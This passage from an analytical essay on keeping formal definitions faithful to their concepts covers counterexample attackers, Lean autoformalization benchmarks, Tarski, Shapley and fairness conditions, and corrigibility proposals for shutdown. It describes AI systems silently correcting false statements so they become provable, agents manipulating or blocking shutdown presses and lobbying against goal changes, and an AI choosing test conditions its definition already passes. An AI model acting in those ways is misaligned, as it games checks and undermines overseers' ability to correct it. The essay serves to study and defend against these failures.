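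Finding no counterexample is weaker evidence than finding one. The paper describes a translation error that its probes couldn't detect. The original theorem says that if a structure-preserving map between groups sends only the identity to the identity, it never sends two different elements to the same place. The translation replaced groups with monoids, which are like groups except that their elements need not have inverses. The paper classes this as a difference of convention and catches it with a separate check on the types of object a statement mentions. But the monoid version, which the probes passed, is false. One small counterexample maps the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, combined by addition, to the numbers 0 and 1, combined by taking the larger. It sends 0 to 0 and every other number to 1, so only 0 goes to 0, yet 1 and 2 both go to 1.

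Another check, from October 2026, looks for proofs of two different answers to the same problem and needs no probes. If the problem has only one answer and Lean accepts both proofs, the formal statement must be wrong. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 12 candies shared among some children who get 4 each, so there are 3 children. An AI system left out the 4 candies each and translated the problem as a request for a number that divides 12, so Lean also accepted a proof that the answer is 6.

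Lin and colleagues trained provers to look for such cases. A prover received a reward of 1 for a proof that worked for one answer and 2 for a proof that worked for two different answers. The trained provers flagged 5.4% of the statements produced by three openly available translation systems. That was about one in eight of the statements that a prover could prove, since fewer than half had a provable answer. When a much stronger translator, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced the statements, the provers flagged 1.8% of the problems. The reward seems to have mattered more than the prover's size. In one comparison, a trained prover with 1.7 billion parameters flagged 2.7% of statements, while an untrained prover with 119 billion flagged 1.9%.

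Evidence of this kind can also correct a judge. Lin and colleagues showed 225 flagged statements to two AI models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, without mentioning that Lean had accepted proofs of two different answers. Both models called 17 of the statements faithful. When told about the two answers, both reversed all 17 verdicts. The follow-up question was leading, but if the original problems had unique answers, the evidence proved that the statements were unfaithful.

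The check misses any wrong statement that happens to have only one provable answer, and it doesn't apply to problems with several correct answers. "Is this robot shutdown-safe?" has no range of numerical answers to try, but an attacker could try different robots. It could check whether the proof about the warehouse robot still works for a robot whose button is disconnected. If the model leaves out button presses, or if "shutdown-safe" means only that the robot lets people press the button, the proof still works, which exposes the flaw. The test wouldn't catch "eventually shuts down" or the assumption that operators press the button only while the robot is idle, because the disconnected robot never shuts down and the proof would fail for it in both cases.

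A third method also starts from cases that should fail. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) altered 12,784 correct steps of mathematical reasoning so that nearly all of them became false, then had eight AI systems translate them into Lean. A faithful translation of a false step is also false, so if the translation can be proved, the system has silently corrected the error. In one case, the system changed an unknown x from a real number to a whole number. The step assumed that 3ˣ = 5, which no whole number satisfies, so the translated statement was vacuous and easy to prove.

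All four translators built specially for Lean often corrected errors silently. The one that translated correct steps best also made the most silent corrections on the three harder sets of problems. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.2, made silent corrections much less often. Cornish and colleagues suggest that training translators to produce correct Lean proofs may have taught them to prefer provable statements. That explanation fits the worry about convenient definitions, but the general-purpose models were also far larger, and nobody varied the training alone.

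They also explain why a perfect score wouldn't prove faithfulness. A translator that turned every true step into 0 = 0 and every false one into 0 = 1 would never fail the test, although its output would have nothing to do with the original mathematics.

### A skeptic that chooses the data

An attacker can be useful even if it never states a counterexample. *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, March 2026) describes a system inspired by the history of Euler's formula. One agent, the conjecturer, looks for patterns in data about surfaces such as spheres and tori (ring shapes) and states them as conjectures. It gets its largest reward when a prover proves one, and a second agent, the skeptic, loses the same amount. The skeptic can't reject a conjecture, but it controls how much weight each surface has in the data the conjecturer sees.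 For example, if the conjecturer has found a pattern that is true only of spheres, the skeptic can show it more tori.

The goal was to rediscover the central idea of homology. Besides V − E + F, mathematicians can describe these surfaces by three numbers b₀, b₁ and b₂, which they calculate from the way the faces, edges and corners fit together. The discovery was that

V − E + F = b₀ − b₁ + b₂.

For a sphere the right side is 1 − 0 + 1 = 2, and for a torus it is 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. The system received only the sizes of certain matrices and two standard quantities from linear algebra. It had to combine these into useful expressions itself, because it was given neither side of the equation. It succeeded in that it proved statements linking the two sides, such as one implying that if b₁ is 0 for one of these surfaces, V − E + F is not 0.

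Aggarwal and colleagues then removed parts of the system and ran it again on spheres and tori.

| Version | Statements that used V − E + F | Statements that used b₁ | Proved statements that used either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 2.5% | 5.7% | 12.7% |
| No skeptic | 2.4% | 4.6% | 5.9% |
| No reward for proofs | 2.4% | 3.2% | 7.0% |
| Pattern search alone, without training | 0% | 0% | 0% |

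Only the full system proved a statement that linked the two concepts. Without the skeptic, the conjecturer used V − E + F about as often, but the share of its proved statements that contained either concept fell by more than half. Its statements were also less varied, with about 0.7 different building blocks per statement, compared with 1.3 in the full system. Removing the reward for proofs also barely changed the use of V − E + F, but the use of b₁, which is harder to notice in the data, and the share of proved statements with either concept both fell by more than 40%. So in this experiment, rewarding provable statements improved the system's concepts, as people who expect proof to lead to good definitions would predict.

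However, the researchers supplemented that reward with checks, added by hand, so that degenerate statements would earn nothing. For example, the checks discouraged formulas that were true of every surface in the data. The researchers call these choices somewhat discretionary. Even so, the full system proved a statement that assumes both b₁ = 0 and b₁ = 2. No surface satisfies both, so the theorem is vacuous, but neither the skeptic nor the checks stopped it.

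The skeptic also didn't need a judge, because a computer could calculate the properties of the real surfaces it worked with. Nobody has a comparable collection of robots with agreed labels of "safe" and "unsafe". The researchers had chosen a concept that mathematicians already valued, so they knew what to look for in the results.

### What an attacker needs from a judge

The small model of drift gives a rough idea of how good an attacker would have to be. In that example, convenient definitions gain on faithful ones by a factor of 2.7 per round. Suppose an attacker examines everything the reviewers accept, and its counterexamples lead developers to discard a share h of the convenient definitions and, by mistake, a share w of the faithful ones. The factor becomes

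2.7 × (1 − h) / (1 − w).

If the attacker never causes a faithful definition to be discarded, it must eliminate about 63% of the convenient ones to stop the drift. If it also eliminates 30% of the faithful ones, that figure rises to about 74%. If it matched the probes' rates, eliminating 89.6% of convenient definitions and 3% of faithful ones, the factor would fall to about 0.3 and the drift would reverse. But the probes achieved those rates on textbook theorems with a settled meaning, and reviewers would have rejected some of the errors without the probes' help.

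With a new concept, h and w depend on the judge. If developers had rewarded attackers whenever Opus 4.5 accepted a counterexample, more than half of the rewards in the 60-item sample would have gone to cases that a typical human rater rejected. Training could make this worse, since the models that Wen and colleagues trained on approval became better at persuading people without becoming more correct. False counterexamples waste time, and an author who has to answer them will also keep changing a definition that was already faithful.

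Developers can make the judge's task smaller if the definition is formal. The definitions in the Counterexample Game were in ordinary English, so the judges had to interpret both the definition and the concept, as in the argument about whether two miles is close. With a formal definition, the attacker can supply a Lean proof that the case does or does not satisfy it, and the judge only has to decide whether the case falls under the concept. Attackers might therefore do better against formal definitions than they did in the game.

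The judge should also be allowed to answer that a case is unclear, and the attacker should get no reward for it. A faithful definition has to match the concept only on clear cases, and make-believe without rules isn't a clear case of a game or of something else. The attacker must also be allowed to report that it found nothing, or it will invent faults once it runs out of real ones. Such a report is weak evidence by itself, so developers could plant known faults in other definitions, as Carlsmith suggests for testing reviewers, and trust the report only for the kinds of fault the attacker usually finds in those tests.

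Someone also has to judge the repair. Suppose the attacker presents the robot that fights people off, and the author adds "and does not fight anyone who reaches for the button". A robot that locks itself in a storeroom still passes. A better clause would forbid the robot to make the button harder to reach, which covers both cases and others that nobody has mentioned. If developers reward the author for surviving each attack separately, the easiest repair is always to add another exception, and the definition will grow like the ones in the game. They could instead test each repair on related cases that the author hasn't seen.

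Searching for counterexamples doesn't settle a disagreement about the concept itself, such as whether a safe robot may take ten seconds to stop. But an attacker can describe a robot that keeps moving for nine seconds towards a person on the floor, and so make sure that people debate the question before anyone relies on the theorem.

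## Whether conditions fixed in advance can hold a definition to its concept

An attacker looks for faults after someone has proposed a definition. People could also decide beforehand what any acceptable definition must get right, as programmers do when they write a program's tests before the program. These requirements, called adequacy conditions, should make it harder to get a convenient definition accepted, because the author can't choose tests that suit the theorem.

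### Tarski's test for definitions of truth

Tarski wanted a definition of "true" to be formally correct and materially adequate. A formally correct definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski’s Truth Definitions* explains, has the form

x is true if and only if φ(x),

where the word "true" doesn't appear in φ, or is provably equivalent to a definition of that form. This rules out circular definitions. A materially adequate definition implies every sentence of the form

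X is true if and only if p,

where p is a sentence and X is a name for it. For example, it must imply that "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. Corcoran and Weber, in *Tarski’s Convention T*, discuss a less famous part of the test, which requires the definition to imply that only sentences are true.

People can judge these equivalences without seeing a definition of truth. Anyone who understands the sentence "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" can accept that it is true if and only if every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, without knowing whether the sentence is true. There is one equivalence for each of infinitely many sentences, so a definition must do more than get a few familiar examples right. Suppose someone defines "true" as "provable in this system of arithmetic", which would be convenient for anyone whose job is to find proofs. Gödel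 showed that any consistent system of this kind cannot prove some true sentences, and the equivalences for those sentences fail under this definition.

The equivalences even determine which sentences are true. Any two definitions that pass the test count "snow is white" as true exactly when snow is white, so they agree about that sentence, and by the same argument about every other. They may not explain truth, though. Rodrigues Filho (2005), in *Sobre a Concepção de Verdade de Tarski*, argues that Tarski's definitions meet Tarski's own criteria but leave out the relationship between language and reality that makes a sentence true. A similar omission would matter less in a definition of safety, which would be faithful if it classified every robot correctly, even if it didn't explain why safety matters.

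### When the conditions leave only one answer

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how to divide what a group gains by working together. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, names four axioms that determine the answer:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole gain.
- Symmetry: players who add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
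- Additivity: if we combine two games into one, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the two.

Suppose Ana can earn 10 alone, Ben can earn 30 alone, and together they can earn 100. We can split this into three simpler games. In the first, Ana brings 10 to any group and Ben adds nothing, so Ana gets 10. In the second, Ben brings 30 and Ana adds nothing, so Ben gets 30. In the third, they earn the remaining 60 only if they cooperate, so by symmetry each gets 30. By additivity, we sum each player's shares across the games, which gives Ana 40 and Ben 60. The general formula in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* averages what a player adds over every order in which the players could join. Ana adds 10 if she joins first and 70 if she joins second, which also averages 40.

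Only one rule meets the axioms, so an author can't pick a convenient one. But the theorem doesn't show that the axioms capture fairness. An equal split of 50 each violates only the null player axiom, and someone who thinks a partner too ill to work should still get a share has a good reason to reject that axiom. A split in proportion to what each could earn alone, 25 and 75, violates additivity, which is mathematically convenient but not obviously part of fairness. *Shapley Value* (Hart, 2008) describes the value as an assessment of a player's prospects, which is different from a fair share. An author who proved something about the Shapley value and called the result "fair" would need a separate argument for the name.

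Uniqueness also depends on the setting. Shapley's axioms allow more than one rule for some kinds of voting game, in which every group either wins or loses, though replacing one axiom with a variant restores uniqueness. If a group's earnings also depend on how everyone else has teamed up, infinitely many rules meet similar axioms, according to *A Value for Games with n Players and r Alternatives*, so an author could again choose among them.

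### Five requirements for an agent that accepts shutdown

The best-known list of conditions in AI safety theory comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*. They imagined an agent with a shutdown button and two utility functions, U_N for normal work and U_S for shutting down, and asked how to combine these into a single function U. They required that

- U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button;
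- U gives it no incentive to prevent a press;
- U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or cause someone else to;
- U gives it an incentive to build other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands;
- otherwise, the agent maximizes U_N.

The obvious combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and gives a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. If the reward is too low, the agent will sacrifice some utility to prevent a press, and if it is too high, the agent will try to cause one, perhaps by doing something alarming.

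Utility indifference, an idea that Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had introduced earlier, adjusts the reward so that the agent expects the same utility either way. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, an agent that takes action a and then sees the button pressed receives U_S plus a correction,

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a].

The correction doesn't depend on what the agent does after the press, so the agent still shuts down. Soares and colleagues also proved that the agent won't give up any U_N just to change the chance of a press.

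That theorem covers causing or preventing a press only when doing so lowers the agent's expected U_N. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected U_N given no press is 10, and the correction makes a press worth 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm. If an arm already existed that pressed the button on heads, the agent would remove it. So utility indifference violates the requirements about causing and preventing a press.

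It also fails the requirement about other agents. An agent writing software for heavy machinery, for example, won't spend any effort making the machinery respond to the button, because the correction compensates the agent for whatever it would lose under U_S. Soares and colleagues saw a tension within the list of requirements here, because they couldn't say how much U_N an agent should give up to keep its creations obedient.

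Utility indifference predated the list of conditions, so the conditions were not strictly fixed in advance. But they described the behaviour the team wanted rather than the formula, so the team could show that a proposal with several attractive theorems was not a solution.

### What later authors did with the list

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) presents an agent that provably meets all five requirements, and a sixth, in worlds without forces hostile enough to break its safety features. The agent uses a correction like the one above. In simulations of a car factory, an agent without the correction cut production to lobby against a change in its goals. In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020), the corrected agent never lobbied, whatever its lobbying power. But a revised version of the 2019 paper mentions a case where an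 agent meets every requirement and is still less corrigible than people would want. One remaining concern in the 2020 paper is that an agent might dismantle equipment its current goal doesn't need. It could then accept a new goal but be unable to pursue it, and nothing on the original list directly forbids that.

Nayebi (2025) proved in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* that no single reward function can satisfy all five requirements across a certain class of environments. This is compatible with Holtman's result because the two papers formalize the requirements differently. In Nayebi's environments, the agent can replace its rewards with a higher constant and counts this as a gain, while Holtman's agents protect their present utility function because they use it to judge the future.

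Nayebi's design replaces the single reward with five, in strict order of priority, starting with a reward for waiting for human approval. Its definition of corrigibility over many steps includes "shutdown on request", which requires the game to enter a shutdown state if either party chooses "off". The rules of the game already guarantee this, so every possible assistant meets the condition, including one that never waits and therefore never gives the human a chance to choose "off". The theorems still have content because of Nayebi's other conditions and the reward for waiting, but a count of the requirements met would include one that is met automatically.

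*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) instead changes the rewards. Suppose that going straight to a target is worth 10 to a robot if it refuses shutdown requests and 5 if it accepts them, and that a detour to disable the requests is worth 9. Hudson's method gives the robot 10 for going straight and 9 for the detour whether or not it accepts requests, plus a small bonus for accepting. Going straight and accepting is then the best choice. Hudson reports that the method meets the first three requirements and the last, with an extension for the one about other agents. A way of blocking requests that didn't reduce the reward would remain equally attractive, so designers have to make blocking reduce it at least slightly.

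Hudson defines a goal as corrigible if the agent's best actions stay the same when the goal is guaranteed to survive any update. A robot rewarded only for smashing its own button would meet this definition, because smashing the button is its best action either way. Hudson aims to remove the incentive to protect a goal for the sake of achieving it, and sets aside goals that value self-preservation for its own sake. Still, Hudson would have had to address this case if the paper had included an explicit condition that a button-smashing robot must not count as corrigible.

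Other papers changed the list of requirements. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) rejects the requirement that agents must not seek shutdown. An agent whose goal is to be shut down would switch itself off once it escaped control, though it might also manipulate people into shutting it down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) drops the same requirement, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps should encourage people to stop it. It also leaves out the requirement about other agents as beyond its scope. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) omits that requirement too, from its three-part list. These authors say openly which problem they are addressing, and a narrower problem can be worth solving. But a reader who saw only the phrase "solves the shutdown problem" wouldn't know that the list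 no longer included the requirement that utility indifference most clearly failed to meet.

Even the modest requirement that agents pursue goals competently can shift. Thorstad describes agents that Cullen and colleagues trained to have no preference about how long they keep running. Cullen and colleagues measured "usefulness" by comparing the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a run of the same length. Suppose a short run yields one coin and a long run yields two. An agent that picks between them at random averages 1.5 coins and gets a perfect score, the same as an agent that always collects two. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. In September 2026, *The Veto Variable* still described designing an agent that is stably indifferent to correction as an unsolved problem.

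### Conditions for "shutdown-safe"

Suppose people had fixed some conditions before an AI researcher defined "shutdown-safe". Of the four convenient definitions, one would leave button presses out of the model, another would require only that the robot eventually shuts down, a third would assume that people press the button only while the robot is idle, and the last would use the name to mean that the robot never prevents a press. The table shows which of these definitions would break each condition.

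| Condition | No presses in the model | "Eventually" shuts down | Presses only while idle | Never prevents a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can press the button | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Someone can press it during a delivery | Caught | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| A robot that stops at every press must pass | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| A robot that disconnects its button must fail | Caught | Missed | Missed | Caught |
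| A robot that works for a year after a press must fail | Caught | Caught | Missed | Caught |

Requiring a reachable pressed state and testing the definition on one robot that must pass and another that disables its button would catch only two of the four. Catching the assumption about idle robots requires a more specific condition, that a press during a delivery is possible under the theorem's assumptions. Catching "eventually" requires testing the definition on a robot that is clearly too slow.

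The condition that a specified robot must satisfy the definition rules out none of these convenient definitions, because they are usually too generous and this condition excludes only definitions that are too strict. It is still worth having because, without it, an author could meet every other condition in the table with a definition that no robot satisfies.

Lean could check every row of the table once someone had described the test robots formally. Someone would also have to check that description, because a formal version of a condition can be narrower than the condition as worded, as happened with the theorem about costly manipulation.

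### Definitions built to pass

A finite list of test cases always leaves room for a contrived definition. Suppose a robot counts as shutdown-safe if it stops at every press of the shutdown button or if it is this particular warehouse robot. That definition meets every condition in the table, and proving that the warehouse robot is shutdown-safe takes one line.

General conditions are harder to satisfy in this way. People could require that if a robot passes, so must any otherwise identical robot that stops sooner after a press. The contrived definition breaks this rule, because a robot that stops halfway through its delivery fails while the slower warehouse robot passes. One such rule covers infinitely many robots, which brings it closer to Tarski's test. The author could still comply by passing every robot that stops by the end of its delivery, but people could then see that the definition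 had been weakened and argue about whether that was acceptable.

Developers could also keep some conditions hidden. In the small model of drift, something has to remove about 63% of the convenient definitions that reviewers accept. If each hidden condition caught 20% of them independently, five would catch about 67%, which would be enough. Real conditions wouldn't be independent, though. In the table, four of the five catch the model without presses, while only one catches "eventually".

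Hidden conditions also become less effective with repeated use. Each rejection gives the system some information about them, and training can use that information even if the system never sees the test. *ShutdownMod* (2026) raises a similar concern that fixed scenarios for evaluating how AI agents respond to shutdown requests can leak into training data. It creates new tests by replaying recorded agent tasks and inserting a shutdown request at different points. A program could similarly generate new robots to test a definition of "shutdown-safe".

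Hidden tests can be unfair to an honest author, who might allow a robot ten seconds to put down a crate and fail a test that allows none. Developers could avoid most of this unfairness by publishing the principles and hiding only the particular cases. The author would then know how slow is too slow, but not which robots the test contains.

### When sensible conditions conflict

The program that flags likely reoffenders has already shown that reasonable standards of fairness can conflict. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate, for example, the probability that a defendant will be arrested again. They considered three conditions:

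- In each group, 30% of the people with a score of 30% reoffend, and likewise for every other score (calibration).
- The average score of people who reoffend is the same in both groups.
- The average score of people who don't reoffend is the same in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate. The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Let b be the share of a group that reoffends, y the average score of its reoffenders and x the average score of everyone else in it. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to b, so

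b = b × y + (1 − b) × x.

This gives x = 1 − y for a group in which half reoffend, and x = (1 − y)/4 for a group in which a fifth do. The other two conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, which is possible only if y = 1 and x = 0, so every reoffender scores 100% and everyone else scores 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that the conditions can be approximately met only in cases close to one of the two exceptions.

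A public dispute of this kind has already arisen over COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use. Critics found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. According to *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019), Northpointe, which owns the score, showed that it was calibrated. Both findings could be right. Calibration is also easy to manipulate. If half of a group has a 10% risk and the other half 50%, giving everyone in the group a score of 30% is perfectly calibrated but hides the difference between the halves.

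An AI researcher that had to prove a score "fair" would be under pressure to drop whichever condition its score failed. Developers can reduce this pressure by giving a proof that the conditions conflict the same reward as the theorem they asked for. They can also check at the start that the conditions are compatible by finding one definition that meets them all. If a condition has to be dropped, someone other than the author should choose which one, and the theorem should replace "fair" with a narrower word, such as "calibrated".

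Tarski also faced a conflict, because in a language that can discuss its own sentences, "this sentence is not true" would be true if and only if it was not true. He kept the condition and narrowed the claim, defining truth for one language at a time from within a richer one. Readers of such a definition can see which language it covers.

### Who writes the conditions

An AI researcher that proposes its own conditions can choose ones that its definition already meets. Three of the four convenient definitions pass the condition "someone can press the button", even though it sounds like a serious test. The system wouldn't need to plan this. If it wrote the conditions and the definition together and developers rewarded it for accepted theorems, training would favour pairs that fit each other.

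A separate author whose reward doesn't depend on the theorem has no such incentive, but may still write weak conditions. If the author is another copy of the same model, it might overlook the same cases. If developers rewarded it for conditions that reviewers liked, it might learn to write lists that only looked demanding. It would be better to reward the author for each known convenient definition that its list excludes, provided the list still admits a definition that experts consider faithful.

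People would still have to approve the conditions, but this is easier than approving a definition. A warehouse worker who can't read Lean can say whether a robot that has disconnected its button should count as safe. In Bowkis and colleagues' terms, the method replaces one fuzzy question with many that are closer to crisp. Some would remain hard, such as whether ten seconds is too long, and people would have to settle those before the system started work.

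Fixing conditions early could also prevent discoveries. The topologists' condition that a polyhedron be "simple" came out of studying a proof, and nobody could have written it down beforehand. An AI researcher should therefore be able to propose a change to the conditions and give reasons for it, as Goldstein and Thorstad did when they dropped a requirement. Someone else should decide whether to accept the change, and should test the new conditions on definitions that passed or failed under the old ones. If only the verdict on the warehouse robot changes, the amendment was probably made for the sake of the theorem.
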